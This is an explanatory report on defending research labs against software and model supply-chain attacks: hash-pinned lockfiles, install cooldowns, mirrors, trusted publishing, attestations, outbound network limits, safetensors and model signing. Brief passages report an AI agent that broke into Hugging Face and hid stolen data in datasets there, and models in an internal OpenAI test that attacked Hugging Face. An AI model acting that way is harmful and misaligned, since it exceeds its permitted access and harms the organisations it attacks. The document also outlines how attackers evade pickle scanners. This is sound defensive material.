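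| Defence | torchtriton, 2022 | Ultralytics, 2024 | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockfile with hashes | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Seven-day wait | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it | Stops it |
| Trusted publishing | No effect | Fails: two releases used it, two bypassed it | Removes the stolen token | Fails |
| Record of origin | Did not exist yet | Valid for two releases, missing for two | Probably no warning | Fails |
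| Approved outbound addresses only | Stops the theft if it covers DNS | Stops the mining | Stops the theft | Probably stops the theft |

The top two rows flatter those defences, because they assume that nobody updated a lockfile or made an exception during the attack.

### How a hash check works

The usual hash, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of the word "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash as a given one. An installer uses this as follows:

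1. The author chooses the package versions, and a tool writes the hash of each file into the lockfile.
2. A colleague installs the project, and the installer downloads each file.
3. The installer calculates the hash of the file it received.
4. If this differs from the hash in the lockfile, the installer stops before it unpacks or runs anything.

A hash also protects users from files added to a release after they pinned its version, which a version pin alone does not. One release on PyPI can contain several files for different systems, and someone with a stolen token could previously add another file to a years-old release. A user who had pinned that version might then have received the new file. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) reports no known attacks of this kind but advises users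 not to rely on the new rule yet.

Hashes help only if the author recorded them from a clean file. Someone who updated a lockfile during the hour when Ultralytics 8.3.42 was on PyPI would have recorded the hash of the release containing the miner. Later installs from PyPI would fail because the file is gone, but a cache or private mirror with a copy would still deliver it, and the hash would match.

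Container images also need to be pinned by hash. The March attack did not affect LiteLLM's official image because its dependencies were pinned, but in October the attacker replaced the image itself. Users who had requested the old image by its hash, rather than by the label "latest", would have kept the clean one.

Installers are becoming stricter. Version 0.12 of uv, a newer alternative to pip, enforces the option that requires hashes (Nesbitt, 2026, *Package Manager Trends*). It also refuses sources that offer only MD5, an older hash function for which attackers can create two different files with the same hash.

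### Waiting before installing new versions

A waiting period, or cooldown, makes the installer ignore any version younger than a set age. A malicious release gets through only if it stays online longer than the wait. The Ultralytics and LiteLLM releases stayed online for 12 hours or less and torchtriton for about five days, so a seven-day wait on PyPI packages would have blocked all three. A three-day wait would have let torchtriton through. *Package managers need to cool down* (Nesbitt, 2026) reports Woodruff's finding that eight of the ten supply chain attacks he examined lasted less than a week.

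The wait also delays good releases. A lab would have seen both effects in the third week of October 2026. eMudhra, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, had created eight of its certificates in a way that let anyone recover their private keys. Someone with one of those keys who could intercept a lab's traffic might have posed as a trusted website. *This Week in Package Management* (Nesbitt, 2026) records that dozens of software projects released fixes. One was certifi, a package that holds the list of certificate companies many Python programs trust. The table assumes that certifi came out on the date in its version number.

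| Release | Lab that updates at once | Lab that waits seven days |
|---|---|---|
| certifi 2026.10.19, a security fix | Protected from 19 October | Protected from 26 October |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, malicious | Infected if it updates between 11:39 and 13:23 UTC on 21 October | Never receives it |

A lab therefore needs a way to install urgent fixes early. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, now proposes security updates at once but by default waits three days before proposing others (GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026)). Such exceptions need care, since a lab that made one for Ultralytics 8.3.42, an apparent fix, would have installed the miner.

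Waiting may also become riskier. LiteLLM (2026) argues that AI agents can use a published fix to work out how to attack people who have not yet installed it, and gave this as its reason for releasing the most serious fixes privately to customers first. LiteLLM sells this early access to companies, so it has an interest in the claim, but Real Python also warns that attacks now arrive within hours of a fix.

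#### Who looks at the new releases

Paterson objects in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* that waiting works only because someone else installs the bad release first. The cases partly support this. Users noticed the Ultralytics miner because their own machines slowed down, and McMahon found the March version of LiteLLM after a crash. If everyone had waited a week to install, those discoveries might have come a week later.

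But someone can examine a package without using it for real work. A security company reported the October LiteLLM release after 27 minutes, and npm now scans packages when their authors publish them. Waiting to install new releases gives these checks time to work. Nesbitt (2026) would like projects to fund a shared review of new releases and, in *Unfinished Work in Package Security*, points to Debian as a model. Debian, a version of Linux, holds new packages back until they meet its requirements and shortens the delay for urgent ones.

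According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *PyPI exabyte year one person safety team*, PyPI has one full-time safety engineer, helped by volunteers and outside reporters. In 2025 they handled 66 per cent of malware reports within four hours and 92 per cent within a day, and the slowest took four days (PyPI (2025)). These times are all shorter than a seven-day wait, but they do not include the time before anyone reports the malware.

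A waiting period for new releases can also fail silently. In May 2026, a contributor to Nx, a software build tool, installed a malicious package 77 minutes after its release. Nesbitt explains that the project had set a seven-day wait, but its pinned version of the installer pnpm was too old to support the setting and ignored it. The latest major versions of npm and pnpm stop with an error on settings they do not recognise.

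### Private package mirrors

An organisation can enforce a waiting period on all its machines by making them download packages through a mirror or proxy server. If the network also blocks direct access to the public indexes, nobody can bypass the wait by using an old installer.

*Nothing Installs at Our Company Until It's a Week Old* (Jurković, 2026) describes a proxy that refused 71 downloads in its first twelve days. The ones Jurković checked were ordinary releases of popular JavaScript packages. Those refusals show how inconvenient the one-week rule is, but twelve days at one company is too short a trial to measure its benefit.

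A mirror can also prevent dependency confusion. If an administrator reserves the name "labtools" for the lab's own package, the mirror never fetches it from PyPI, even if a stranger has uploaded a package there with the same name and a higher version number. A mirror that took torchtriton only from PyTorch's index would likewise have protected its users from the fake version on PyPI.

A mirror that keeps copies of packages protects a lab when an author deletes one, but it may also keep malware that PyPI has already removed, so someone has to delete the bad version from the mirror too.

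### Pinned build actions and submodules

A lockfile covers the packages a program needs, but usually not the components that build and release it. In March 2026, attackers moved the tags of one such component, trivy-action, to their own code. Workflows that named a full commit identifier instead of a tag would have kept running the old version.

According to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link*, the compromise of another component, tj-actions, leaked secrets from 23,000 repositories. Nesbitt traces that March 2025 attack back through several earlier ones, each involving credentials or components that connected one project to the next.

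Pinning a component does not pin everything it uses. If the component downloads a script that someone can change, or restores files from a cache that an outsider can write to, altered code can still run. Dholakia and Jaff report that LiteLLM pinned all its GitHub Actions within days of the March attack. In October the attacker had the organisation owner's token and could edit the release instructions directly, so the pins made no difference.

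Many projects have not pinned their components. Nesbitt's *GitHub Actions security in Python packages* (2026) describes a May 2026 scan of the workflows behind PyPI packages with a linked GitHub repository. daily.dev's summary of the results, under the same title, reports 86,000 repositories with unpinned components but does not give the total scanned, so the share is unknown.

Git pins each submodule to a specific commit, so the main risk comes when a maintainer updates it. Before accepting a newer commit, the maintainer should check that the repository address still belongs to the same people and read what has changed. A small lab can realistically do this for two or three submodules, but not for hundreds of transitive dependencies.

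### Trusted publishing

Trusted publishing protects release uploads. A maintainer tells PyPI which repository and workflow may publish the package. At each release, PyPI checks the workflow's signed identity statement from GitHub and issues a token that is for that project and expires within minutes. The project therefore has no permanent token for an intruder to copy. In 2025, attackers altered workflows in many GitHub repositories to send stored PyPI tokens to an outside server. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) reports that the attackers obtained some tokens but apparently never used them on PyPI, which then cancelled them.

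The March attack on LiteLLM depended on a stored token. But LiteLLM could not simply have turned on trusted publishing, because it ran its builds on CircleCI, which PyPI does not accept for this purpose (Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*). It would have had to move its release process first, as it did after the attack.

Trusted publishing fails when an attacker controls the workflow. The October attacker made LiteLLM's genuine release process fetch code from a different repository, then published the result through the approved route. At Ultralytics, the planted cache corrupted the package before the approved workflow uploaded it. Ultralytics had also kept an old token, which let the attacker bypass trusted publishing.

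Projects can reduce the risk by building and publishing in separate workflows, as *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* advises. Malware that runs during the build then cannot request a publishing token. It can still alter the package that the second workflow uploads, so separating the workflows would not have prevented the first compromised Ultralytics releases.

### What a signed record of origin proves

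Nesbitt explains that a signature can prove several different things. If a package index signs every file it receives, the signature shows that a mirror has not changed the file since, but a malicious file uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a real release.

PyPI supports two kinds of attestation. A publish attestation confirms which trusted publisher uploaded the file, while build provenance also links the file to a source commit and a set of build instructions. The workflow signs with a short-lived certificate tied to the workflow's identity, so there is no permanent signing key to steal (*A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026)). PyPI has checked each attestation at upload since it introduced them (PyPI (2024)).

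In November 2026, PyPI added a security tab to its project pages that warns when a project's records disappear, change or conflict with its history (PyPI, 2026). The last two malicious Ultralytics releases would probably have triggered a warning, because they lacked the attestations that earlier releases had. A package that never had attestations gets no warning, and PyPI stresses that a missing record does not mean a file is malicious.

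Checking the records in October 2026 would have wrongly reassured LiteLLM's users. LiteLLM acknowledges that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" version 1.107.0. The signature correctly showed where the release came from, but it could not show that the code was safe. Someone checking the build provenance might have noticed the change of source, but only if it listed the repository from which the workflow had fetched the code.

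A stronger test is to rebuild the package from the project's official source and compare the result with the published file. The Ultralytics source code was clean and the October LiteLLM release came from the attacker's repository, so a rebuild should have revealed a difference in both cases. Outsiders often cannot rebuild a package, however. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026) found that between 14.7 and 42.4 per cent of packages on PyPI, npm, RubyGems and Crates.io (the Rust index), depending on the index, had no valid link to their source.

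#### How many projects use them

| Measure | When | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projects using trusted publishing on PyPI | End of 2025 | More than 50,000 |
| Files uploaded to PyPI through trusted publishing | 2025 | More than 20% |
| Files uploaded to PyPI with an attestation | 2025 | 17% |
| Packages whose latest version has an attestation, on the four indexes | 2026 | 2.0% to 6.6% |
| Repositories behind PyPI packages that still use a stored token | May 2026 | 44,000 |

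The three figures for 2025 come from PyPI, the fourth from *Reproducibility is Not Enough* and the last from daily.dev. The share of uploads is much higher than the share of packages, probably because active projects release often and more often have modern workflows. In the fourth row, an abandoned package counts as much as a busy one. Neither figure measures the share of packages in a typical research environment that have attestations.

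Users also have to understand the records. Researchers funded by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) interviewed maintainers, security specialists and people who install packages. OpenSSF's *Clearer Security Signals* (2026) reports that people could not tell what a status label proved from the label alone, and that most cared more about whether a package was useful than whether it was secure. People who install a package from a script without opening its project page will also miss any warning there.

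### Isolated machines and outbound limits

If a malicious package gets past these checks, isolation can limit what it reaches. A researcher can run unfamiliar code in a container or virtual machine that holds no keys and cannot access their home directory. A firewall can block all outgoing connections except those to approved addresses.

pip's "isolated" builds do not provide this protection. They keep a package's build tools apart from other Python packages, but as Nesbitt points out, the build still runs with the user's full permissions. Malicious build code can read an SSH key just as the user can.

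Limiting network access to a list of approved addresses works better than blocking a list of forbidden ones. The March LiteLLM malware sent its data to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own, and nobody would have thought to forbid it in advance. The fake OpenAI model's script fetched its command from a public text-sharing site, which a training job has no reason to contact.

Two cases show how an approved list can fail. The torchtriton malware sent stolen files through DNS, so a network that blocks websites but lets any machine send DNS queries outside would not have stopped it. The agent that broke into Hugging Face hid some of its stolen data in datasets on Hugging Face itself, which many labs would have to approve because their models come from there. A machine that downloads its files first and then runs with no network avoids both problems.

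Large laboratories describe similar controls. OpenAI said in 2024 that its research clusters block outgoing connections by default, and Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun to limit how much data could leave the systems holding its model weights. Outsiders have little evidence of how well these controls work. In July 2026, models in an internal OpenAI test still managed to attack Hugging Face.

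### Safer model files

Safetensors removes the hidden-command problem by leaving out instructions altogether. A file has three parts:

| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| First 8 bytes | The length of the header |
| Header | The name, number format, shape and position of each array |
| Remainder | The numbers themselves |

A program that loads the file reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and it never calls a function named in the file. If the Microsoft researchers had shared their image models in this format and users had accepted no other, an intruder could still have changed the weights but could not have hidden a command in them.

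The format protects only the weights file, so a malicious script or settings file stored beside it can still do harm.

#### Scanners for pickle files

Many older models exist only as pickle files. A scanner reads the file's instructions without carrying them out, and raises an alarm if they name a function on a list of dangerous ones. Attackers have found several ways around such scanners:

- They use a dangerous function that the list does not include.
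- They compress the file in an unusual way, so the scanner cannot open it.
- They damage the file after the harmful instruction. The scanner may give up with an error, but Python follows the instructions in order and runs the command before it reaches the damage.

In February 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face that combined unusual compression with a damaged file. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked them as unsafe.

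Allowing only a short list of harmless functions is safer. PyTorch's restricted loading mode does this and became the default in version 2.6, released in January 2025. Earlier versions had a flaw that let a specially made file run code even in restricted mode, so the setting alone does not protect a project that uses an old version.

#### Pinned revisions

A script can request one exact commit of a model. The account and model here are invented:

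```python
model = AutoModel.from_pretrained(
    "oldlab/vision-model",
    revision="FULL-COMMIT-IDENTIFIER",
)
```

If a stranger takes over the name "oldlab" and uploads a different model, the requested commit does not exist there and the download fails. The same line would have protected users if someone had used one of the tokens Lasso found to replace Llama 2, because the altered file would have had a new commit. Setting the revision to a branch name such as "main" gives no protection, because the branch moves to each new commit.

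Pinning a commit does not show that the commit was safe, and it does not cover weights stored outside the hub. Microsoft, which shared its weights through a plain download link, could have published each file's hash in the GitHub repository, where an intruder with only the storage token could not have changed it.

#### Signed models

OpenSSF released version 1.0 of its model signing tool in April 2025. The tool hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. The publisher distributes the signature in a separate file next to the model. Users then run the tool to recalculate the hashes and check that the expected person or organisation signed them.

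An intruder with a write token for Meta's repositories could have replaced both a model and its signature file, but could not have signed as Meta without a separate credential. A user who checked the signer's identity would have noticed the change. This protection is lost if the build system that holds the hub token can also sign. A valid signature also does not show that the training data was safe, so a publisher could unknowingly sign a model with a backdoor.

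NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue, but there appears to be no public count of signed models on Hugging Face. Few users are likely to benefit from signing until the programs that load models check signatures automatically.

### What academic groups can afford

Small projects can no longer assume that attackers will ignore them. Scientific Python, a community of research software projects, warns in its security guide that AI has made it easy to find and exploit weaknesses in smaller packages. The guide cites a count showing 4.5 times as many malicious packages in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025.

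Most of these defences cost no money. In an afternoon, a student can create a lockfile with hashes, set a seven-day wait, choose safetensors files and pin the model's commit. Keeping the versions current takes longer, and someone has to remember to do it. Mirrors and outbound limits need an administrator, so a department or computing centre should generally run them rather than each group.

A group that publishes a package twice a year may not need an elaborate release system. *How to publish to PyPI using GitHub Actions securely* argues that maintainers whose publishing method is already secure should not feel pressured to change it just to use trusted publishing. Keeping a permanent token on a shared machine would not count as secure.

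### Old flaws in reproducible code

Exact pins help other researchers repeat an experiment, because a new version of a library can change the results. But exact pins also preserve old flaws, such as the one in Transformers' handling of settings files. Similarly, a project that pins PyTorch below 2.6 loads pickle files without restrictions by default.

Waiting periods do not help with ordinary flaws because, as Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* explains, these are in packages that passed any waiting period long ago. An audit tool can compare a lockfile with a list of known flaws, and uv gained a command for this in 2026. But somebody still has to update the code, and the researchers behind a five-year-old paper may have left research.

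Authors can keep the original lockfile as a record of the experiment and add a second one with current versions for people who want to build on the code. Anyone who needs the exact old environment can run it on a machine with no keys and no network connection. Readers who only need the method can install the current versions and check whether the results still match the paper.
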